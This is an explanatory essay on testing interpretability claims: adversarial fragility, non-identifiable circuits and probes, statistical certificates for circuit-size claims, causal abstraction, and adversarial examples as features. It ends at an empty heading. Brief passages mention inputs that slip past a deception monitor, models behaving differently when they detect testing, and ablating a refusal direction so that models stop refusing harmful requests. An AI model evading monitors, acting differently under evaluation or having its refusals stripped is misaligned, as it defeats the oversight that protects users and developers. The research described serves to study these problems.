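# Testing claims about what neural networks do internally when the networks are fragile and unlike human minds

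## Claims about a model's inner workings and two obstacles to testing them

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does well on examples. Developers write the training procedure but not the steps by which the finished network turns a photograph into the word "dog" or a question into an answer. In almost all cases they do not know those steps, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025).

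Interpretability research tries to recover the steps a network takes to compute its outputs. It produces interpretive claims, which are statements about what a model represents, how it computes something, or what it believes or aims at, rather than what it outputs. Scoring the outputs cannot replace such claims. Barez, Wu and colleagues note in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that two networks can give identical outputs but compute them in quite different ways, one by a robust rule and the other by a shortcut that holds only for familiar data.

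Claims about a network's inner workings are hard to test even though researchers have full access to the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that researchers know every weight, can compute the output for any input and can alter any intermediate number exactly, yet still lack a description of the network at the level of an algorithm. Two obstacles account for much of the difficulty. The first is adversarial fragility, which means that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input, or to the numbers inside a network, can produce large changes in the network's output or a measuring tool's results. The second is non-human structure, which means that the variables and procedures inside a network may not match the concepts people would use for the same task.

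### Activations, features and the main tools

As a network processes an input, it computes intermediate numbers called activations. At a given step they form a list *h*, often thousands of entries long, which one can treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the activations track, such as the presence of a dog in a photograph. Researchers often take a feature to be a direction in activation space, so that the further *h* extends along the direction, the more strongly the property is present. They look for directions because single neurons tend to respond to several things that people see as unrelated. Barez and colleagues also require a feature to be causally relevant, meaning that strengthening or suppressing it changes the behaviour connected with the property.

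A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to detect a property from a model's activations, *h*. It is often just a weighted sum of the activations with a cut-off. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates *h* as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, so *h* ≈ *Dz*, where *D* is the dictionary and almost every number in *z* is zero. A person or a language model then labels each entry based on the inputs that activate it most.

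Circuit analysis looks for a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out a given task. Activation patching is a way of checking a proposed circuit. Researchers replace the activations of some components *S* with those from another input and measure

effect of *S* = *M*(output on *x*) − *M*(output on *x* with *S* replaced),

where *M* is some number of interest, such as the score of the correct answer. If *S* really carries the name of the speaker in a sentence, then swapping *S* between two sentences should swap the name in the output.

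### Three kinds of interpretive claim

Some claims are about what a model represents, for example that a particular direction represents dogs. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, find that the word "feature" is ambiguous in such claims. It can mean the vehicle, which is the direction or pattern of activity inside the network, or the content, which is the thing in the world that the vehicle stands for. An experimenter can locate a vehicle exactly and still be wrong about its content. They ask what would make a representation one of cats rather than of dogs or cat-shaped things. A high correlation with cats does not answer this, because cat-shaped things also correlate with cats.

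Other claims have the form "the model computes Y by procedure Z". The standard example is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 + 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12 if the sum exceeds 12. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned to do the task with a Fourier transform, which in effect turns each number into an angle and adds by rotating. Both procedures always give the right answer, so checking the answers cannot show which one a model uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that an explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer.

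Other claims say that the model believes or intends W, for instance that it believes a tester is watching or intends to mislead the user. Philosophers call belief, desire and intention propositional attitudes, because each is a stance towards some proposition. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for seeking such descriptions of AI systems, because understanding a system requires knowing what it is aiming at and what it takes the world to be like, the counterparts of desire and belief in a person. But people disagree about what would make such a description true. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contrasts representationalist theories, which locate a belief in an internal representation, with dispositionalist theories, which define it by its correspondence to behaviour, and notes that no theory of belief is universally accepted.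 A probe that separates true statements from false ones is therefore good evidence of belief on the representationalist view but rather weak evidence on the dispositionalist one, unless the model also acts on what the probe detects. Philosophers also distinguish occurrent attitudes, which are active at the moment, from dispositional ones, such as a belief someone holds while asleep. Activations recorded during a single answer seem better suited to detecting occurrent attitudes.

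### Adversarial fragility

Let *f* be a network or a measuring tool, *x* an input to it, and ε a small positive number. Then *f* is adversarially fragile at *x* if

there exists a change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε such that *f*(*x* + δ) differs from *f*(*x*).

The bars denote a measure of size, commonly the largest change to any single entry or the Euclidean length. If *f* returns a number rather than a category, "differs" means "differs by more than a stated amount". The input *x* can be an image or a list of activations that a probe receives. Because the definition says "exists", one bad change within the allowed size is enough to meet it, however unusual that change may be.

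A weighted sum shows how this happens. Suppose a score is the sum of 10,000 inputs, each multiplied by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1. If every input moves by 0.01, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, each adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to the score, and the total shift is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. If a coin toss decides the direction of each move instead, the contributions mostly cancel. The average shift is then zero, and the typical shift is √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1, a hundredth of the first shift, even though every input still moves by 0.01.

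Random tests can miss this sensitivity entirely. Suppose a classifier's classification changes when its score rises by 1. A change aligned with the weights achieves that by moving each input by only 0.001. A tester who tosses a coin to decide whether each input moves up or down by 0.01, a step ten times larger, needs a result ten standard deviations from the average. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of that is below one in 10²¹ per attempt. A million random trials would almost certainly find nothing, and the tester might well conclude that the classifier is stable.

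Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave this account in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). With *n* inputs and an average weight of size *m*, an aligned change shifts the score by ε*mn*, so the effect grows with the number of inputs even though the change to each input stays the same size. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) contains a theorem that a linear classifier can withstand random noise about √*d* times as large as the chosen changes it can withstand, where *d* is the number of dimensions. For *d* = 10,000, this gives the factor of 100 above. According to *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), someone who can only choose the best change within a random subspace of *k* dimensions needs a change about √(*d*/*k*) times the minimum. If the subspace has one hundredth of the dimensions, the change must be about 10 times the minimum.

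The gap between random and directed search also appears in deep networks, which are not weighted sums. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained networks to tell apart pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. A directed attack succeeded on about 90% of the test images. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each susceptible image. Random changes up to twice the length of the smallest successful attack fooled the network on 0.17% of those images, changes up to five times the length on 2.57%, and changes up to ten times the length on about 41%. With larger images from ImageNet and the standard network ResNet50, the attack worked on 94.2% of images, while random changes up to ten times its length worked on only 2.5%. The drop from about 41% to 2.5% is in the direction the theory predicts, but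 the task and network also differ between the two experiments, so dimension may not be the whole reason.

Training a network with random noise also does little to protect it. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a network that classified handwritten digits and caused errors on 89.4% of the altered images. The error rate was 86.2% after training with random noise of the same size per pixel, and 17.9% after training on directed changes.

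Researchers disagree about how far dimension causes fragility. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) argues that adversarial examples arise when the classifier's boundary lies close to the data, whatever the dimension. The linear case partly supports this, since a shift of 10 doesn't change any classifications if typical scores are in the thousands. Dimension determines how much more effective a directed search is than a random one, but a small change can succeed only if the boundary is close enough. Sutton and colleagues add that if typical points lie very close to the boundary, random noise exposes the errors too, so the errors stay hidden only when there is a reasonable margin. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, found that attacks become consistently easier to construct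 as dimension rises, but left open whether the cause is geometry and data or the networks' architecture. Testers don't need to settle this question, because good results on random changes are weak evidence about deliberately chosen ones whatever the cause.

### Non-human structure

Suppose researchers find a direction that is active on 2,000 photographs of dogs and inactive on 2,000 photographs of other things, and they label it "dog detector". Suppose also that the network is tracking collars, which every dog in the collection wears and nothing else does. The label fits all 4,000 images but would fail on a dog without a collar or a goat with one. Sharkey and colleagues cite a very similar real case, in which image models identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them.

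A network that seems to detect dogs might instead track a blend of fur texture, lighting and background blur that happens to accompany dogs and has no name in any language. No existing word would then be the right replacement for the label "dog". Barez and colleagues allow for this case by defining a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that need not have a natural human description. The Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat as a conjecture, holds instead that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. They think the search for mechanisms is intractable if the conjecture is false, which is a reason to hope it is true but not evidence for it.

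Williams and colleagues dispute an assumption behind much of this worry, that a network has one true set of parts. SAEs of different sizes divide the same activations more coarsely or more finely, and Williams and colleagues think both divisions may be legitimate, just as cells and organs are both parts of a body. That seems right about levels of detail, but it doesn't resolve the collar case, where the label "dog detector" leads to false predictions at any level of detail.

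### How the obstacles damage a test

Most interpretive methods involve a search over inputs that excite a component, directions in activation space or candidate explanations. A large enough search returns something that passes the test even when there is nothing to find. If a million directions each sort twenty pictures into "dog" and "not dog" no better than a coin would, each has a one in 2²⁰ chance, or roughly one in a million, of getting all twenty right. On average, about one direction will have a perfect record by chance.

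Training a probe is a far more powerful search than going through a list. A linear probe on 4,096-dimensional activations can fit any labelling of 4,097 examples, even a random one, unless the examples happen to line up in some special way. Its accuracy on its own training examples is therefore almost no evidence. Testing on fresh examples removes this artefact, but it can't show whether the probe detects dogs or collars if the new photographs come from the same source, because the dogs in them wear collars too. "Dog" and "collar" then fit every available observation equally well, which theorists call non-identifiability.

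The two obstacles are hardest to deal with when they occur together. Suppose an auditor adjusts an image step by step to make a supposed dog detector as active as possible, and the result looks like coloured static. The detector may track a pattern found in both the static and dog photographs, in which case the label is wrong. Or it may track dogs, and the auditor has found the equivalent of the aligned change in the linear example. The auditor cannot tell which from the static alone. Similarly, when an experimenter adds a direction to a network's activations and the output changes, the network may ordinarily use that direction as a variable, or the direction may just be one of many that would change the output if added.

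The tools for studying networks are fragile too. A linear probe is a weighted sum, so the arithmetic of the 10,000 inputs also applies to it. A small coordinated change in the activations can change the probe's output greatly, even if the activations barely move by any ordinary measure of distance. An attacker who controls only the model's input text must produce that change indirectly, which may be much harder.

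### Average-case and worst-case claims

Let *e*(*x*) be the error of an interpretive claim on input *x*, for example the gap between what a proposed circuit predicts and what the network does. An average-case claim is that the mean of *e*(*x*) over some distribution *D* of typical inputs is at most α. A worst-case claim is that *e*(*x*) is at most τ for every *x* in some set *A*. Sutton and colleagues describe classifiers that are probabilistically stable but deterministically unstable, so they satisfy an average-case claim but violate the corresponding worst-case claim.

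Most claims in interpretability research are about averages. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness relative to a data distribution, and Barez and colleagues define a circuit's necessity and sufficiency using averages over a set of prompts. Sampling works well for testing such claims. If 10,000 inputs drawn at random from *D* produce no failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate under *D* is below about 3 in 10,000, but those trials provide almost no information about the worst input in *A*.

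For many purposes, good average performance is enough. A spam filter that errs at random on one message in 10,000 is excellent. Safety is often different because something may select the inputs that cause errors. An attacker who finds one text that gets past a monitor for deception can send it every day, however rare it is in ordinary traffic. A model that behaves differently when it detects signs of a test produces a similar selection without an attacker, since *D* during testing differs from *D* in use. And where a single failure would be catastrophic, even a low error rate may be too high if the system is used very many times. For these reasons, a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting, will often need a worst-case claim. The claim needs to hold only for a set *A* that covers the inputs the setting allows, not for every conceivable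 input.

Claims of absence raise the same problem, but for mechanisms instead of inputs. The claim "This model contains no circuit for deception" is about every circuit in the model, but a search that finds none covers only the circuits it examined. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state what their search covered, for instance by reporting that they found no such circuit among the components and connections in the top tenth by attribution score, an estimate of each one's influence on the output.

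## What theory says experiments can settle about a mechanism

Checking a network's outputs cannot show which procedure it uses, as the clock arithmetic example showed. Looking inside the network helps, but more than one explanation can still fit the observations, even when they include experiments on its internal parts.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1, and two internal units, A and B, each copy it. The network outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1, so the output always equals X. A common test of a proposed circuit is to set every unit outside it to 0 and check that the output stays the same. A alone passes, because it still copies X when B is set to 0. B alone passes for the same reason, and the pair passes too. Preferring smaller circuits makes the problem worse, because it rules out the pair, which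 is the correct description, and leaves a tie between A and B that no rule that treats them alike can break.

Intervening on A and B separately does settle the question. When X = 0 and A is forced to 1, the network outputs 1. If B alone determined the output, it would be 0, so that explanation fails. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out A alone in the same way, which leaves only the explanation that involves both. Adding interventions can only shrink the set of explanations that predict every result correctly. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates, since a backup pathway may be active only in some contexts.

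The general definition works like this. Let q be a question about the network, such as "what does it output if we force A to 1?", and let μ be a distribution over such questions. For each candidate explanation e in an allowed set, define

L(e) = the average, over questions q drawn from μ, of D(the network's answer to q, the answer e predicts),

where D measures the discrepancy between two answers. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one e in the allowed set has the smallest L, apart from harmless relabellings. With only the switch-off test, A, B and the pair all have L = 0. Identifiability therefore depends on the questions researchers ask and the explanations they allow, and not on the network alone.

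### Four ways a claim can fail

The paper's title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time tested a great many spots in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found some that seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures.

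Estimation error occurs when a result depends on the particular sample, random seed or analysis settings. With enough tests, some will succeed by chance, as in a search through a million directions. Correcting for the number of tests, or repeating the analysis on fresh data, removes most of these false hits.

Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the allowed kind fits badly. Suppose two internal units each take the value 0 or 1, and the network uses whether they differ. A linear probe on the two units can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, which is 75% if they are equally common. More data will not raise that figure, because the probe can use only a weighted sum of the units. The smallest achievable L measures misspecification, and the paper recommends reporting it.

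Units A and B are an example of non-identifiability. Three explanations fit the data perfectly, even though the experimenter has made no statistical mistake, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish among them.

The remaining failure is that researchers measure one thing and claim another. For example, a probe can read a city's latitude and longitude from the activations of the language model Pythia-160m. But a linear probe on the embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for the words before any layer has processed them, already accounts for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. A good score at a later layer therefore shows that a probe can decode location there, not that the model's layers computed it.

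Statisticians have standard remedies for estimation error, and comparisons with networks that lack the mechanism, such as ones with random weights, expose much of the mismatch. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats non-identifiability as the deeper problem and distinguishes two sources. With probes and SAEs, many different predictors fit the same data, and the main remedy is to allow fewer kinds of explanation. With circuits, several pathways may each be enough to produce the behaviour, and the main remedy is to ask more questions through targeted interventions. The paper concludes that the most common interpretability tasks are not identifiable. It supports this with the two-unit example and a long list of documented cases, some from small networks that researchers could search exhaustively. This evidence makes the conclusion plausible for large models but doesn't prove that any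 particular claim about one is non-identifiable.

### The information distance and the cost of a claim

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of when more and better experiments can settle a claim, and how many are needed. It is a recent preprint, so other groups have had little time to check its proofs and experiments.

They describe a mechanism θ by the probabilities with which a system responds to interventions. An experiment a might set one unit to 1, let the network run for a step and record two other units. Under θ its results follow some probability distribution P(θ, a). A claim about the mechanism is true under some mechanisms and false under others. The information distance D* measures how far the true mechanism θ is from the nearest mechanism θ′ that makes the claim false:

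D* = max over w, min over θ′, of Σ w(a) × KL(P(θ, a) ‖ P(θ′, a)), summed over the experiments a.

Here w(a) is the share of trials that go to experiment a. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average amount by which one trial raises the log odds of θ over θ′. Taking the minimum finds the rival that is hardest to tell from the truth, and taking the maximum finds the mix of experiments that makes them easiest to tell apart.

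He and colleagues call a procedure a certificate of level α if it lets an experimenter stop after any trial and declare the claim established, with a chance of at most α of ever doing so when the claim is false. This must hold under every mechanism that makes the claim false, however the experimenter chooses the next trial and however long the experiment runs. They prove that if D* = 0, no amount of data helps, since a certificate then leads to a declaration with probability at most α even when the claim is true. If D* is positive, any certificate that is sure to succeed needs on average at least

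log(1/α) / D*

trials, and an adaptive experiment approaches this minimum as α becomes very small.

To keep the error rate α at 0.05, the evidence must favour the claim over every rival by odds of about 20 to 1, or natural log-odds of about 3.0. If the log-odds against the nearest rival grow by D* = 0.01 per intervention, the minimum is about 300 interventions. Cutting α to 0.001 raises this only to about 690, but cutting D* to 0.0001 raises it to about 30,000.

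A D* of 0.01 is realistic for claims about circuits. Suppose the claim is that swapping certain activations changes the answer as predicted on more than 90% of prompts. If the true rate is 94%, D* is about 0.0102. If it is 91%, D* is about 0.00057 and the minimum number of trials is over 5,000. For a success rate τ + Δ just above a threshold τ, D* is roughly Δ²/(2τ(1 − τ)), so halving the gap to the threshold roughly quadruples the minimum number of trials.

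He and colleagues also construct two systems for which D* is zero if the experimenter can see only inputs and outputs. One is a recurrent network of four noisy units that feed back into one another. The other is a chain in which each unit passes a noisy copy of its value to the next. In both, the output after two steps equals the input with probability 0.578, whatever the starting state, so input-output trials at that delay can't distinguish them. Recording one interior unit as well gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so in about four.

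Access to only some of a network's units can leave a similar ambiguity. In networks of this kind with two hidden units, recordings of the other units depend only on the product of the hidden units' reliabilities, so longer recordings cannot separate the two factors, but a single intervention on a hidden unit can. Choosing which units to intervene on may therefore matter more than recording for longer.

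D* is defined relative to a set of rival mechanisms. If the researcher leaves out the true mechanism, perhaps because it corresponds to no human concept, the guarantee does not cover it.

### Why a wide margin can be expensive to establish

A claim that is true by a wide margin can still be hard to establish if it concerns a quantity that a researcher computes by selecting one thing and then reporting another. He and colleagues' main example is integrated information (φ), a number that one theory of consciousness identifies with the degree of consciousness. They take no side on that theory and use φ because it is a hard test case for measurement.

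To compute φ, researchers compare every way of cutting a system into parts. Each cut severs some connections and destroys some of the system's power to constrain its own past and next states, a loss the theory measures in bits. φ is the total loss from the cut that has the smallest loss per severed connection. In one of He and colleagues' networks, a cut through 3 connections loses 0.27 bits and a cut through 10 loses 0.89 bits, which is about 0.09 bits per connection in both cases. Because the two are so close, a tiny change to one unit's reliability decides which cut is selected, and φ jumps between 0.27 and 0.89.

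The claim that φ is greater than 0.5 holds by 0.39 bits on the high side of the jump, but a mechanism just across the edge, where the claim is false, produces almost the same data. Close to the edge, D* = 0.594h², where h is the distance to it. At α = 0.05, the minimum number of trials is about 3,200 when h = 0.04 and about 13 million when h = 0.000625, although the margin hardly changes. In simulations over this range, the certificates required 8 to 14 times the minimum number of trials. Among 6,000 mechanisms for which the claim held by at least 0.13 bits, the 99th-percentile number of trials was 880 times the median.

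Measuring the size of a circuit has the same structure. A researcher selects the sets of components that pass some threshold, then reports the size of the smallest. If the best set barely passes, confirming that it passes takes many measurements, even if the reported size is well below the limit in the claim.

### Equally accurate networks with different circuits

He and colleagues measure circuit size with interchange interventions, a form of activation patching. They run the network on a base input but replace some components' activations with those from a donor input that calls for a different answer. The intervention succeeds if the network then gives the donor's answer. The circuit size at threshold τ is the number of components in the smallest set whose success rate exceeds τ.

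They trained 30 small recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to read a string of bits and track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. They computed the exact success rate of every set of units over all 512 combinations of three-bit prefixes and suffixes. At a 90% threshold, the smallest circuit had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

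He and colleagues repeated the exercise on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and on five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in random seed. Each prompt names two people and then repeats one of the names, and the correct continuation is the name that appears once. All six models chose it on 98.9% to 99.8% of prompts. The components were attention heads, which move information between words, and the experimenters swapped their outputs only at the last word. Meeting the 90% threshold takes three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the other five models. They tested all 144 heads and all 10,296 pairs of heads in each model, so these counts are exact for their 2,048 prompt pairs.

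The counts are somewhat less reliable than they look because they depend on the threshold. The best set of three heads in GPT-2 small succeeds on 90.5% of prompt pairs, and the best pairs in two of the other models succeed on 90.5% and 90.7%. Among the 14 candidate heads that He and colleagues searched exhaustively, a threshold of 91% would add a head to the count in all three models. In one model, the count at a 95% threshold went from two to three and back to two over the second half of training, as the best pair's success rate moved between about 94% and 96%. The contrast between GPT-2 small and the other five models is firmer, since the best pair in GPT-2 small succeeds on only 46.6% of prompt pairs and the best pair in each of the others succeeds on more than 90%.

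If two models use different numbers of heads, the information is spread differently in them. That difference alone doesn't show that their algorithms differ, because three heads in one model might share a step that two heads carry out in the other. Equal numbers of heads don't show that the algorithms are the same either.

### Certifying claims about circuits

Researchers commonly estimate a circuit's success rate on a batch of prompts and treat the estimate as the true rate. He and colleagues simulated this practice on claims that were false by half a percentage point. The simulated researcher accepted a claim if any candidate set scored above the threshold, which led to accepting the false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Their own certificates accepted no such claim in 3,600 trials.

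A certificate avoids the error by keeping a running score that never goes below zero and, if the claim is false, isn't expected to grow. The score starts at 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 when the claim is false is at most 1 in 20. The experimenter declares the claim established only if the score reaches 20. For the claim that some set of at most k heads works, the score can be an average over the candidate sets, because one good set is enough. Multiplying the candidates' evidence is also valid, but it took 5 to 143 times as many interventions in the language models.

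The claim that no smaller set works takes more interventions to test. It is a claim of absence, so the experimenter must rule out every smaller set. In larger models, excluding every pair of heads took between 110,000 and 330,000 interventions.

He and colleagues then audited seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters on the name task, the recall of capital cities and a simple multiple-choice task, covering sixteen combinations of model and task. For each combination, a search proposed sets of heads and a pilot estimated how often each set worked. The researchers then registered claims of the form "some set of at most k heads succeeds on more than τ of prompts", along with the resources they predicted each would require, before running the certificates on newly drawn prompts.

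They registered 224 claims, audited 223 and certified 220, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim. The three uncertified claims all used a 98% threshold in the smallest model, where the sets succeeded on about 98.1% of prompts and 200,000 interventions per claim were not enough. The number of interventions needed fell within the predicted range for 89% of the certified claims, so a pilot can predict it fairly well. In six of the sixteen combinations, the upper and lower limits on circuit size were equal, which fixed the size exactly. For example, on capital cities, the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters needs two heads, while the versions with 0.5 and 3 billion need three, and all three models are at least 99.9% accurate.

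They applied the same method to refusal. In the five models that refuse most harmful requests, they certified with 120 to 200 interventions per model that removing one direction from the activations stops refusal on more than 90% of such requests. Across all 572 harmful requests in the test set, the models refused 65% to 91% before the removal and at most 1.4% after it. Adding a direction of this kind made the models refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests. The experimenters counted a response as a refusal if its first 12 tokens (words or pieces of words) contained a phrase such as "I cannot", so they did not test whether the rest of the response was harmful.

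The figure of 220 out of 223 shows that pilots predict certificates well, but it does not estimate how often published circuit claims are true, because He and colleagues registered a claim only if the best set in the pilot had already beaten the threshold by at least 0.2 percentage points. Seven thresholds and two circuit sizes for each of sixteen combinations make 224 possible claims, and these overlap, since a set that succeeds on more than 95% of prompts also succeeds on more than 90%. The error level applies to each claim separately, so researchers who tested 100 false claims could certify up to five of them on average. Every certified set also beat its threshold on a separate validation sample, which is reassuring.

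The guarantee also requires that each test prompt be drawn independently from a fixed source, and that the experimenter choose which set to test before seeing the prompt. For the capital cities, the source was a list of 67 countries and six sentence templates. A certificate obtained there covers only the average over those sentences, with a proper error bar, so it does not extend to the same question in another language, in the middle of a long conversation, or in wording that an attacker has chosen.

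### Matching a network to an algorithm

The audits test which heads carry an answer, but not how the network computes it. Causal abstraction tests claims about the steps of that computation. A researcher writes down a simple algorithm with named variables and looks for a map that translates the network's activations into values of those variables. To test the match, the researcher runs the network on a base input and a donor input, translates the activations, replaces one variable's value in the base run with the donor's, translates back and runs the rest of the network. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such trials in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's answer after the same replacement.

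How much the test can show depends on how tightly the map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables is restricted. Suppose a network does clock arithmetic by rotating angles, but a researcher claims that it computes the ordinary sum and then subtracts 12 where necessary. Suppose also that each of the 144 pairs of hours produces different activations at some layer. If any map is allowed, the researcher can use a table with 144 rows that lists the ordinary sum for each pattern of activations. To replace a sum of 14 with a sum of 9, the researcher swaps in the activations of a pair that adds up to 9. The network then answers 9, just as the algorithm would. The claim passes every such test even though the network never computes the ordinary sum, because the researcher did the addition when filling in the table.

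In 2025, Denis Sutter, Julian Minder and colleagues called this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers allow arbitrarily complex maps, causal abstraction becomes trivial, because almost any network will match almost any algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites their finding that such methods can produce explanations even for networks with random weights. If researchers allow only linear maps, a match is more informative, but a failure may just mean that the network stores the variable in some other way, which is a real possibility if networks have non-human structure. Researchers could compromise by allowing maps of moderate complexity, but they would then have to decide how much complexity is too much, and the accuracy score doesn't determine that.

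Certificates do not help with this, because the mistake is in inferring the claim about the algorithm from the score. In the table example, the interchange-intervention accuracy really is 100%, and an experimenter could correctly certify that it exceeds 99%.

### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence singles out the causal claim. They argue that a paper which claims to have found the cause of a behaviour should say in its abstract that the claim is causal and name the strategy that supports it. The main text should then list the assumptions, test at least one of them or say what finding would count against it, and explain how the conclusions change if an assumption is false. Lin and Liu take the practice from econometrics, where authors must normally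 state the conditions under which their data can show that one thing causes another.

Their central distinction is between a validation score, which records what happened in a test, and an identification assumption, which is the reason that result supports one mechanism over its rivals.

| Method | What researchers usually report | What they must also assume |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Swapping the components changes the output | The swap does not act through some other, normally inactive pathway, and the circuit is complete |
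| Sparse autoencoders | Strengthening a feature changes behaviour | The dictionary matches the model's own features, and these do not split into smaller ones |
| Causal abstraction | A high interchange-intervention accuracy | The search found a real correspondence and did not construct one |
| Probing with ablation | Removing the probed information changes behaviour | The information sits in the place the experimenter removed, and nothing of it remains elsewhere |

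Some of these assumptions have proved false. Lin and Liu cite a study that trained SAEs of different sizes on the same model and found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one. They also cite work on activation patching in which the patched direction was not the one the behaviour depended on. In both cases, other researchers had relied on the assumption without stating it.

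Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers to show that the gap is widespread. None had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed some assumptions in part, and four stated none. Five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three more did so with caveats. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and one person coded them, so the counts illustrate the problem but do not estimate how common it is.

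A second audit recorded no section on assumptions in any of 30 papers, but this is weak evidence because its two coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract can hardly reveal whether the main text has such a section. The coders also agreed only weakly on whether a paper partly disclosed its assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

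Many researchers would reply that they are doing engineering and do not need a unique explanation. If a description of a network predicts its behaviour and helps people to control it, they may not care whether another description would do as well. Lin and Liu answer that people who don't make causal claims can describe their results without causal words, and the rule will not apply to them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes more to the engineers. It holds that a network has no single correct explanation independent of someone's purpose, but that once researchers have fixed the questions, the allowed explanations and the measure of error, it is an objective matter which explanation does best. Where several do equally well, researchers should report all of them. The paper adds that usefulness also needs statistical care, since a benchmark that scores explanations on usefulness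 can reward a spurious one if it lacks controls or error bars.

The engineers' reply seems right for some uses and wrong for others, as the network with units A and B shows. Someone who only wants to predict the output from X can use the explanation "A carries the signal" and will never make a mistake. But someone who uses it to try to stop the network from passing X on will switch off A and find that B still passes it on. An engineer can leave a tie between explanations unresolved as long as they give the same answer to the question at hand. They may well give different answers about whether disabling a circuit will remove a dangerous behaviour, and then the engineer needs an experiment that distinguishes between them.

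## Adversarial examples and comparisons with human perception

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a network gives a wrong answer. Because networks compute weighted sums, thousands of tiny coordinated changes can add up to a large effect, but this does not explain what the coordinated pattern consists of. The pattern might be a quirk of one network's weights, or it might be a real regularity in the data that people do not notice. In the second case, a description of the network in everyday words would leave out something the network represents.

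### Learning from images with the wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many adversarial patterns are real regularities. They define a feature broadly, as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if

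average of *y* × *f*(*x*) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0,

and robustly useful if

average of [min over δ of *y* × *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0,

where δ ranges over the changes an attacker may make. A useful feature that is not robust helps to classify ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse its link to the label.

A feature that people don't notice can still classify images very accurately. Suppose dog photographs contain a fixed pattern that moves each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image up or down by 0.005, and cat photographs contain the opposite pattern. If each number also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise would hide the pattern from people, but a weighted sum over the whole image would separate the classes about 99.7% of the time. An attacker who may change each number by 0.01 can turn the dog pattern into the cat pattern exactly.

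To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues first trained an ordinary network on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset. For each training image, they chose a target class and altered the image slightly until the network assigned it to that class. They then gave the image the target's label, so a picture people would still call a dog might be labeled "cat". They trained another network from scratch on only these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. They chose the targets at random in one version of the experiment and by a fixed rule in the other, such as always using the class that follows the image's original class in the list. They repeated the experiment on a reduced version of ImageNet.

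| Images used for training | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary reduced-ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, targets set by a rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% on CIFAR-10. Under the fixed rule, the visible content of every training image points to a wrong answer, so a network that learned only from what people can see would label ordinary dogs as the next class and score close to zero. The 43.7% must come from the small alterations, so these contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs and help to classify them.

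The same idea explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. If two networks learn the same fragile patterns, a change to those patterns affects both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered images and found that attacks on the original network more often fooled the designs that had learned more from those images.

They concluded that as long as a network relies on such patterns, an explanation cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. Methods that tidy up an explanation to make it look sensible hide part of what the network uses.

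### Objections to the experiment

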